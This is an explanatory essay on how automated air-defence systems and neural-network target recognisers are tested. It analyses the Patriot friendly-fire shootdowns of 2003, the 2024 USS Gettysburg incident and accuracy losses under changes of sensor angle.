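Both accounts show a weakness in the safeguards. The new procedure required a person to act before a launch, but in Hawley's account the tactical director did not realise that his action would cause one. The procedure was at most 11 days old, and nobody seems to have tested it with crews under pressure. In CENTCOM's account, the operators relied on agreement between two batteries, but two Patriots with similar radars and software may well make the same mistake.

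An Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general officer, concluding that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. CENTCOM eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Two in 41,000, or two in eleven

In his last email home, White wrote that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003). With more than 1,000 aircraft over Iraq every day, even a very reliable classifier had many opportunities to make a mistake.

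The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, published these figures in its report on the Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (each one flight by one aircraft) in the 30 days of the campaign. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriots were defending. The Patriots engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable success. They also engaged two friendly aircraft.

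The error rate per sortie was

$$\frac{2}{41{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}500},$$

or about 0.005 per cent. But of the 11 occasions on which Patriots fired at something, two were mistakes, and

$$\frac{2}{11} \approx 18\%.$$

The figures differ so much because there were so few enemy missiles. Let $N$ be the number of friendly sorties, $f$ the chance that a Patriot engages any one of them, and $M$ the number of enemy missiles, all of which the Patriots engage. The expected share of engagements that hit friends is then roughly

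$$\frac{Nf}{Nf + M}.$$

With $N = 41{,}000$, $f = 1/20{,}500$ and $M = 9$, this gives 2/11. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would have produced 2 wrong engagements out of 902, or 0.2 per cent. To reduce the share of wrong engagements to 1 per cent with only nine missiles, $f$ would have to fall to one in 451,000, 22 times lower than in 2003.

A weapon that would perform well in the war its designers expected can therefore perform badly in a different one. The Defense Science Board similarly thought that largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software, suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The anti-radiation criteria did even worse. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the only time an American Patriot engaged a supposed anti-radiation missile, it shot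 down the Tornado.

Neither rate is precise, because two accidents are too few for a good estimate and sorties are only a rough measure of exposure, since some aircraft passed several Patriots and others never came near one. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, which would make the error rate per sighting far lower than one in 20,500. Demonstrating a rate that low in advance would take an enormous number of test flights.

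### What the tests had already found

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot's automated engagement logic misclassified aircraft and missiles. In operational testing, typical users try a system in realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission. MANPRINT was the Army's programme for taking soldiers' abilities into account when it designed equipment. At a rate of one wrong engagement in 20,500 flights, there would probably have been none in a test of ordinary length. The tests may have revealed the fault because the testers chose difficult cases, or because misclassification was much more common than wrong engagements and the computer or the crew usually corrected it in time.

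Software upgrades did not fully address the causes of the misclassification, and the findings were not incorporated into training, tactics or operating procedures. Hawley is unsure whether anyone told the crews' commanders. He writes that they either did not know or knew and did little about it.

The IFF problem had a similar history. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The board said it was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the problem properly.

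In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on automation in air defence, based on research in other fields. He argued against relying on automatic mode but did not persuade training and system developers. After the shootdowns, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he is describing how others ignored his advice. The test reports are not public, so readers cannot check whether any test showed a descending jet classified as an anti-radiation missile, or only classification errors of some kind. But Hawley's 2007 report also criticizes his own profession. He reviewed about 20 years of MANPRINT assessments and found no discussion of whether operators could still supervise a system that had become so automated. The Defense Science Board's independent finding about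 IFF also makes it more plausible that the Army knew about serious weaknesses and tolerated them.

The claim that testers found the problem is thus best supported for misclassification in general and for IFF. In the F/A-18 shootdown, there is no report that any test had produced a false track from interference, and testers could hardly have examined a standby procedure that commanders invented after the war began.

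The tests also did not check whether operators could correct the computer's errors, as the Army was depending on them to do. Developers knew that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, but according to Hawley, nobody verified this by experiment. In principle, the experiment would have been fairly simple. Testers could have shown trained crews a mixture of real threats and misclassified friendly aircraft, given them a minute or less for each, and counted how many friendly aircraft they shot down.

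The findings had little effect for several reasons. Officials tended to describe operators' failures as isolated training problems and put them off, and Hawley says most were never dealt with. When an operational test revealed a hardware or software fault, the programme manager had to produce a plan to correct it, and an evaluator monitored progress. For training faults, the evaluator could inform the responsible command but could not require an answer. Priorities may also have played a part. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites a congressional study that put spending since 1991 on the Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles at $3 billion.

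### Why crews trusted the computer

Operators can catch a computer's mistake only if they are prepared to doubt it. According to Hawley, the Patriot community instead taught "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The RAF board made a similar finding about what crews learned. Psychologists call the resulting over-reliance automation bias, which leads people to monitor a machine's output poorly and accept its recommendations without checking.

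The Army's own inquiry criticised the use of rote drills in training. Crews practised the steps of an engagement until they could perform them quickly, and instructors assessed them on those steps. The drills prepared crews to engage a real missile but did not teach them when to hold fire on a false one. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. After the Gulf War, the Army had reduced both the experience of its crews and their training.

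Boredom made the task harder. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" when he asked for Hawley's help in 2004. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours in case it makes a mistake. When it does, they have very little time to work out what is happening in the sky, how the computer has interpreted it, and what the computer will do next. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

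Crews had some reason to trust the system. The Patriots stopped all or nearly all of the ballistic missiles they engaged in 2003, and no attacking missile caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. A crew that hesitates over a real missile may not get another chance to stop it, and Dhahran had shown that failing to fire could be deadly. Hawley accepts that crews can also trust automation too little, especially when many missiles arrive together.

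After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved. This made another fratricide much less likely, but ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. Hawley thinks the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war, though Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots had to stop.

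### Testing the crew together with the machine

Hawley's main recommendation on testing is that the Army should measure soldiers' performance as part of the system's performance. The Army's test planners classed soldiers' performance as a separate "supportability" issue and collected much of their evidence about it through questionnaires. Questionnaires are a weak substitute for measurement because operators who do not understand a new function often cannot tell that they are using it badly.

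He also wants testers to confirm that the participants are competent before the test begins. If an untrained crew shoots down a friendly aircraft in a trial, testers cannot tell whether the software presented the aircraft misleadingly or the crew did not know how to read a good display. Planners sometimes script events so that weak crews can get through them. The Army then holds its test but learns little, which congressional auditors call a "hollow test".

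Finally, someone should be required to respond to findings about training and procedures, just as with findings about equipment. The Defense Science Board added that crews should train on confusing scenarios with surprises they haven't been told about, and that operators should have more control over engagements.

The Army wrote new software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the deficiencies that had appeared in Iraq. It also tried out a larger coordination centre, where more people would examine each engagement than the two in a battery's control van. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and instructors taught crews to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change was the acceptance that the system is not always right. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after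 take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's transponder could fail.

Hawley's laboratory took part in the operational test of the new software in about 2006 and found that fratricides, and conditions likely to cause them, were still "all-too-frequent". The computer lost tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections. The crews had attended the planned training but had not reached its performance objectives, so by Hawley's own reasoning the test cannot show how much of the problem lay in the software. It does show that the new software and typical crews were unsafe together. An Army evaluation found that operators needed more training to use the software than the current standard provided, but the request to release it mostly left out the training problems.

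Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in operational tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned and crews faced situations they had not trained for. He gives no numbers, so we can't tell whether the rate had fallen. The content of training had changed, but training was not much longer, and crews still moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient. He did not consider Patriot units high-reliability organisations, the term researchers use for groups, such as aircraft carrier deck crews, that keep accidents rare in dangerous work.

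### Kuwait, March 2026

The Iraq cases are not enough to attribute later friendly-fire losses to automation before investigators have established the cause. On 2 March 2026, local time, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking, and that it was investigating the cause.

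Many people assumed that a Patriot was responsible. Three days after the incident, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described this as the general consensus and connected the losses to the dangers of AI in weapons, while conceding that the cause might be software, human error or both. By then, The Wall Street Journal had already quoted an unnamed American official who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cited unnamed sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. While the investigation was under way, CENTCOM declined to comment on the fighters' role.

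The latest official description comes from the Congressional Research Service. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (Valduga, 2026) reported on 24 September that the Service's data list the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire. The listing does not explain why they were fired on. CENTCOM does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, and no official finding so far attributes the losses to a machine's error. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, a faulty display or a failed IFF exchange could still have misled him, or he could have misidentified the aircraft with all his equipment working.

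## Aegis warships: testing software, doctrine and crew together

The US Navy's Aegis system links a warship's radar, computers and missiles to defend the ship, and often those around it, against air attack. The radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), and a computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and the weapons. Aegis testing comes closer to the testing Hawley wanted for the Patriot, because the officers who will use the automation help write its rules and try them out with their own crew. Even so, in December 2024 an Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

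### How a crew sets the automation

Command and Decision follows "doctrine" statements. In most military writing doctrine means the principles by which forces fight, but on an Aegis ship a doctrine statement is closer to a small program. It describes a kind of target and fixes how much the system may do about it without a person. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) lists four settings. (A track is an object the radar is following, and a firing solution is the set of calculations needed to hit it.)

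| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Work through the engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Decide whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets the doctrine's criteria | Nothing, but a person can intervene |

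Only Auto-Special makes Aegis an autonomous weapon system. Crews can combine settings, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning. A classification error then also changes how much control people have, because if the system mistakes a friendly jet for a cruise missile, it can fire without human approval.

Scharre's main source is Captain Galluch, who had commanded the Aegis destroyer USS Ramage. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts doctrine for the threats it expects in the region, and the captain approves it. Only the captain may activate it, unless he has delegated that power in writing to the officer on watch. Some doctrine is for ordinary conditions, and some is for "saturation", when more missiles are coming in than a watch of ten or twelve people can handle. Galluch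 was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, provided it was tested and ready. The Patriot's operators in 2003, by contrast, chose among a few modes whose rules other people had written years earlier.

A key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch adds a physical control. Unless someone turns the key, no voltage reaches the launchers, whatever the software does. Galluch's team demonstrated this to Scharre in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the system fired a few seconds after the officer turned the key, and he turned it back as soon as the missile launched. In the last run, they destroyed the simulated missile in flight.

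Scharre concluded that the crew did not trust the automation, which he meant as praise. The U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* quotes him saying that to compare Aegis with an unsupervised weapon, you would have to switch on Auto-Special, point the ship at the enemy and have everybody get off. A demonstration for a visitor is weak evidence of what a tired crew would do in a long fight, but it shows what the Navy trains crews to do.

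### Testing the rules and the people

*Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) defines a combat system as "men, equipment, and computer programs". On most warships of that time, the major components first worked together after shipbuilders had installed them. For Aegis, engineers connected the parts at a test site on land before delivery, although they had to simulate some sensors and weapons. The Navy also fired live missiles from a prototype at sea. Joint tests can reveal harmful interactions between components that each pass their own tests.

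The ship's own doctrine needs separate tests because the factory tests don't cover it. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires them to describe the combat system's capabilities and limitations in a form that helps officers develop doctrine. According to Galluch, crews then check how doctrine statements overlap when several are active at once. When the ship arrives in its operating area, the first thing the crew does is switch off the missiles with the Fire Inhibit Switch, activate the doctrine and see whether anything in the area would make the system fire.

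Suppose one doctrine statement covers any fast object descending towards the ship, and a business jet crosses overhead every morning on its way to a coastal airport. During the test, the system tries to engage the jet but no missile is launched, and the crew then narrows the statement. This is validation because it compares the statement with real traffic. A similar trial in Kuwait might have shown that the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles also matched jets coming in to land.

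The trial is also limited to the traffic that passes while it runs and to the condition of the identification equipment that day. It cannot show whether operators will fire by mistake when under attack.

Formal tests of Aegis had more serious weaknesses in the 1980s. Ding's *Machine Failing* describes a GAO review based on interviews from 1987 and 1988. The test site was on land and could not fire missiles, and the version tested there differed from the one in the fleet. In tests at sea, threats came from a predictable area and aircraft leaving the range signaled that a test was about to begin, so the crews who passed had known roughly where and when to expect an attack.

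A live firing also tests only part of what a ship and its crew must do in combat. Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem*, an opinion piece, quotes a statement that the Gettysburg successfully launched a missile and intercepted a target with updated combat software in 2024. If so, the ship could hit a target, but a test against a single target would not show whether the crew could pick out a friendly aircraft among enemy missiles.

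### The Gettysburg shootdown

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts, which were fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the carrier launched its first strikes on Houthi targets. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected.

A few hours later, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier. The Gettysburg misidentified the first as a cruise missile and fired an SM-2 interceptor at it. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the two men on board watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. Rescuers later picked them up. About a minute after the first shot, the ship fired at the second jet, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

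The Navy released a redacted report of its investigation a year later. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

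Press accounts of the report do not mention which doctrine setting was active. The investigators treat the launch as the captain's decision, so it was probably not an Auto-Special engagement.

**Identification and data-link faults.** IFF and Link 16 should both have marked the jets as friendly. Link 16 is a radio network through which ships and aircraft exchange data automatically. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the case, explains that every participant uses a Link 16 message called PPLI (Precise Participant Location and Identification) to report its position and identity without anyone having to speak.

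Both systems had been failing for weeks. Link 16 dropped out repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening. Sailors told investigators that the IFF display showed out-of-date returns, failed to show replies in the encrypted Mode 5, and did not match IFF replies with tracks from the network ships use to share radar data. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems.

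At least part of the IFF problem was in the software. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. Another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and its officers took no part in planning that day's strikes. The air-defence plan did not reach every unit. When commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships, the Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to object. His crew then came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed.

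Nobody had properly reported the IFF failures up the chain of command. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre, where operators follow the battle on their screens, and did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The jets appeared as unknown contacts, although other data should have shown that they were friendly. Investigators judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). They also criticised sailors for relying too much on the ship's technology and for failing to challenge the decision.

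The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up) in the group, and omits the equipment problems the investigation found. A Navy spokesperson did acknowledge to Task & Purpose that there were "material deficiencies" in the IFF and PPLI systems. The investigators judged the captain's decision imprudent partly because his equipment and crew were both deficient and he could have known this and compensated.

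Software faults existed, and a working IFF system would probably have identified the jets. But a missing IFF reply explains only why the jets were "unknown". The published accounts do not explain how an unknown contact was then taken for an incoming cruise missile, or whether a computer or a person made that mistake.

### Perrow: some combinations will always escape

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory to explain disasters in which no single failure was remarkable. It applies to systems that are both complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways operators cannot easily see, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

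Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre retells. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown it was closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Perrow described the essence of such accidents as "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence".

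On this theory, more testing reduces accidents but cannot end them, because there are more combinations of faults than testers have time to try. Suppose a warship has 30 possible faults, each either present or absent. There are $\binom{30}{2} = 435$ possible pairs, which testers could work through. The Gettysburg had at least four technical problems that night (IFF, Link 16, its own reduced radar coverage and the early-warning aircraft's radar), and there are $\binom{30}{4} = 27{,}405$ ways to choose four. A computer could simulate them all, but a human crew testing one an hour around the clock would need more than three years.

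The best Aegis evidence for Perrow's argument is an older case. In July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. Ding describes one reconstruction, by a Navy captain named Dotterway, in which Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then automatically changed the label to 4131 to match another American ship's. The number 4474 went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have heard about an aircraft that was descending.

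If that is what happened, each part worked as intended, but together they misled the crew. But Ding argues that the developers should still have addressed the risk of automatic renumbering, at the very least by having the system alert operators to it. He also mentions a rival explanation, that somebody misread falling distance as falling altitude.

The Gettysburg fits the theory less well. The events were fast enough to count as tightly coupled, but the main failures were already familiar. Sailors knew that IFF was unreliable, and the Tornado's crew were killed in 2003 when their jet, also friendly but unidentified, flew home past air-defence missiles.

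### High reliability: the organisation matters more than the test

According to high-reliability theory, groups such as aircraft carrier and nuclear submarine crews operate safely because they practise constantly, learn from small failures, and let experienced people on the spot make decisions. On this view, the value of a test depends on how the organisation responds to it.

*Army of None* presents Aegis as a success of this kind. Scharre wrote that nearly 30 years had passed without another incident like the one involving the *Vincennes*, and that this "doesn't come from testing alone". Hawley doubted that the Army could match it. He told Scharre that Aegis crews use their system every day around the world and so get honest feedback on how good they are. He described the Navy's leaders as "absolutely paranoid" about another such incident.

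That record was counted in years at sea, but the risk of fratricide arises mainly when a ship is ready to fire. By Galluch's own account, a ship might sail for months with no doctrine active. Thirty mostly quiet years could not show how crews would perform in a campaign like the one that began in late 2023. More than 30 American warships took part in that sustained combat, and the Houthis tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg's mistake.

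Still, much of the investigation describes how the Gettysburg lacked the habits that the theory recommends. The ship had hardly practised with its group, operators did not pass on equipment failures, and nobody effectively challenged the captain. Scharre had counted the captain's control of the weapons as a safeguard, citing Galluch's 18 years of service. But the Gettysburg's captain made the wrong decision, and his experience did not help much when the information reaching him was poor.

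If a clean record shows that an organisation is reliable and an accident shows that it had stopped being so, no outcome could count against the theory. The theory is useful only if somebody can spot the decline before an accident. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, thought he could have done so. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group from the condition of its equipment and its crews' proficiency, both of which were measurable before the first shot.

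### Ding: the decisions came years earlier

Ding thinks both theories start too late, after the military has received its software. He cites a study of military aviation accidents in which the concept stage accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions. He expects the waterfall process, which consults operators only near the end, to produce confusing displays as well as hazards that developers discover too late or not at all. Even thorough late testing then has little value compared with testing that involves operators while the design can still change.

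The Vincennes case supports him. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He argued, at one point "literally screaming" at his boss, that the display should show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The display did not show this, so operators in combat had to compare two readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting lasting a few hours. His account may be biased because he lost the argument, but the missing indicator is a plausible reason why people misread a correct altitude.

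Scharre draws a different lesson from the same accident, suggesting that more automation might have helped. The airliner was flying a commercial route and sending a civilian IFF signal, so a system following well-written doctrine would not have fired at it. The two views are compatible, since a clearer display and a second assessment from the computer could each have made the crew hesitate.

For the Gettysburg, Ding's theory explains the fleet-wide IFF fault better than the other two do, because no captain could have fixed it through training. It explains less about why people who knew of the fault did not tell the next shift. The Navy was also still changing the software. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reported nine months before the shootdown that the Navy and Lockheed Martin had already sent new software to destroyers fighting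 in the Red Sea. Those updates were for ships shooting down Houthi missiles and drones, and the large effort on IFF that officers described came after the Navy had lost a jet.

### A test that includes the crew

An experiment could have exposed the Gettysburg's problem without testing 27,405 combinations. Testers could adapt the experiment that nobody ran on Patriot crews, mixing threats with friendly aircraft, and use the software and doctrine that the ship is about to deploy with. IFF would work in some runs and fail intermittently in others, and testers would tell the operators about the fault in half of the failing runs. Some runs would include a change of shift.

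They would then count the friendly jets engaged and time how long the crew took to notice the fault and to cease fire. If crews made mistakes only when they did not know about the fault, better reporting would be the urgent remedy. If they made mistakes even when warned, the ship would need a repaired IFF system or stricter firing rules before it sailed. Testing software and crew separately could not distinguish these cases.

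The Truman's group had little opportunity to do anything similar. One official told investigators that he wanted a joint exercise "longer than two days", because the units had to work through a list of tasks and never had time to find out what did not work and try something else. The Navy has since begun 15 training initiatives. A senior official told reporters that he could not say "with full confidence" that the service had addressed everything that could happen.

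Faster software updates make this kind of test harder to keep current. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (2026), Taylor reports that automated testing and virtual copies of ships' systems now help the Navy decide quickly whether an update is ready for a deployed ship. Ding would presumably welcome the shorter cycle. But Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* points out that frequent updates can force the Navy to retrain its people regularly, and that scripted exercises can hide a decline in their technical skill. The Navy can repeat an automated test on the day an update is finished, but the crew may be at sea, in combat, and still used to the old version.

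## Target recognition networks that pass their tests and fail in the field

The Patriot and Aegis computers classified aircraft by rules that people had written, so an investigator could compare a wrong answer with the rule that produced it. Many newer target recognisers are neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures and have no such rules. One of these networks can identify 97 per cent of vehicles correctly in familiar places but 23 per cent in new ones, and its reported confidence may not reflect the difference.

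### How a network turns a picture into a label

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and passes the totals to another layer that does the same with its own weights. After many layers, it produces one score for each label its makers chose. Suppose the labels are tank, truck and tractor, and the scores for a picture are 5, 2 and 1. A formula called softmax converts each score $z_i$ into a share of 100 per cent:

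$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$, $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the shares are about 94, 5 and 2 per cent (they add up to 101 because of rounding). The program reports a tank with 94 per cent confidence.

The shares always add up to 100 per cent. If the picture shows a haystack, the network still has to divide that 100 per cent among tank, truck and tractor, unless its makers added a label for "none of these". Confidence also depends on how far apart the scores are, which can change without altering the answers. If all three scores doubled, the network would still choose the tank, but with 99.7 per cent confidence.

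A network's weights are internal numbers that are adjusted by training, not written by hand. The code that multiplies and adds is short, and it can be the same whether the network recognises tanks or tumours. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), vision models may have hundreds of millions of weights, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. A reviewer could have seen that the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad by reading them, but can't tell by reading a weight whether it should be 0.0173 or 0.0174.

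The department regards AI that follows human-written rules as "just software", which testers can handle with standard methods. It considers traditional comprehensive testing no longer feasible for many learned components, partly because small input changes can change the output and the output depends on the training data in complicated ways.

### The Air Force experiment

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well when one sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. With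 that data, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

The 90 per cent was the program's own estimate, not a score from an earlier test. Military Times later interpreted it the same way, but its article relies on Defense One and so is not independent confirmation. Simpson was speaking from memory or notes, and the report of his remarks omits the accuracy in the original conditions, the number of pictures and what counted as a correct answer. The figures are good evidence of a large failure, though they give only a rough idea of its size.

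Defense One calls the change a "subtle tweak", although the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. Any of them could have caused the failure. To find out which, testers would need to try all eight combinations, such as the old sensor with one missile viewed from overhead. If accuracy fell in all four overhead combinations and in none of the others, the angle would be the cause.

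Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, which makes this a generalisation error. No one has reported an attack or a coding fault. Testing revealed the error while the program was still experimental, but only because somebody tried a second sensor.

In a sales presentation in October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated a targeting algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article about the UNIDIR report *Known Unknowns*, describes the episode. A single video cannot give an error rate, and the article does not mention which labels the algorithm had. If the algorithm had no label for trees, it would have been in the same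 position as the network with the haystack. A test made up only of military and civilian vehicles would not have revealed the problem.

In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous systems work as intended only if the data they collect in the field match the data from development and testing, and that war makes this unlikely. He concludes that they will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". *Popular Science* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for a group of people. If testing had revealed this error, soldiers could watch for it. Otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

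"Impossible to anticipate" seems too strong for the Air Force case, because anyone who knew that the training pictures were oblique could have expected trouble with overhead ones, even though nobody could have predicted which pictures the program would get wrong. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Holland Michel also wants a finer classification that separates foreseeable failures from unforeseeable ones. For changes of angle and place, researchers can even measure the loss of accuracy in advance.

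### What a change of angle or place costs

The most detailed measurements come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path and works at night and through cloud. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) flew such a radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place, from bare soil to woodland, at four depression angles (measured down from the horizontal). They trained networks on images from some conditions and tested them on images from others. Random guessing among the 40 types would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

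| Difference between training and test | ConvNeXt, a standard image network (% correct) | Best of ten methods (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Depression angle, 15° to 30° | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Depression angle, 15° to 45° | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Depression angle, 15° to 60° | 21.3 | 21.3 |
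| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 21.1 | 29.0 |
| Simple scenes to cluttered ones | 16.5 | 33.6 |

Distribution shift caused these falls, and the table shows that some shifts lower scores far more than others. The smaller training set could have exaggerated the effect of the angle, because the networks had 68,091 training pictures in the random split but only 24,361 when they trained at 15°. However, the networks that trained on a single polarisation also had 24,361, and ConvNeXt still scored 83.1 per cent on the other polarisations, compared with 43.1 per cent across the three new angles. A shortage of pictures can therefore explain only a small part of the loss.

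In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) removed the problem by training every network on 230 pictures of each vehicle type. He trained networks on every selection of one, two or three of the four angles and tested them on the remaining angles. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39 per cent at 30° and 26 per cent at 45°.

More varied training did not help. Networks that trained only at 30° scored 71.0 per cent at 45°. When half of their pictures came from 15° instead, they scored 63.9 per cent, because fewer of the pictures were from the more useful angle. Shaya did not test whether adding many more pictures at every angle would change this. But with a fixed budget, an air force that expects to view targets from overhead seems to need training pictures from close to overhead rather than a broad mixture of angles.

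The radar results make the angle a plausible main cause of the Air Force failure but cannot confirm it. Simpson did not specify what kind of sensors the program used, and replacing one sensor with another may be a bigger change than switching between two frequency bands. Infrared cameras on drones have similar problems. According to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), weather, altitude, sensor and time of day vary substantially between datasets of these images, and even within a single dataset.

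Collecting the right pictures takes a lot of time and labour. The ATRNet-STAR project took nearly two years, including six months of collection by eight people and about four months of labelling by 14 more. It used civilian vehicles that the researchers could hire, whereas a likely enemy's missile launchers are harder to obtain. Developers increasingly make up the shortfall with simulated pictures, but Liu and colleagues note that simulated radar pictures differ from measured ones in their background, their noise and the way the target reflects the signal. Training on them can therefore introduce another distribution shift.

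### Networks that recognise the background

Suppose an army trains a network on pictures of enemy rocket launchers, nearly all of them in forest clearings. The network may learn to recognise the clearings instead of the launchers. It would do well on test pictures from the same collection, but in the field it would identify a logging truck in a clearing as a launcher. Researchers call such an accidental cue a shortcut.

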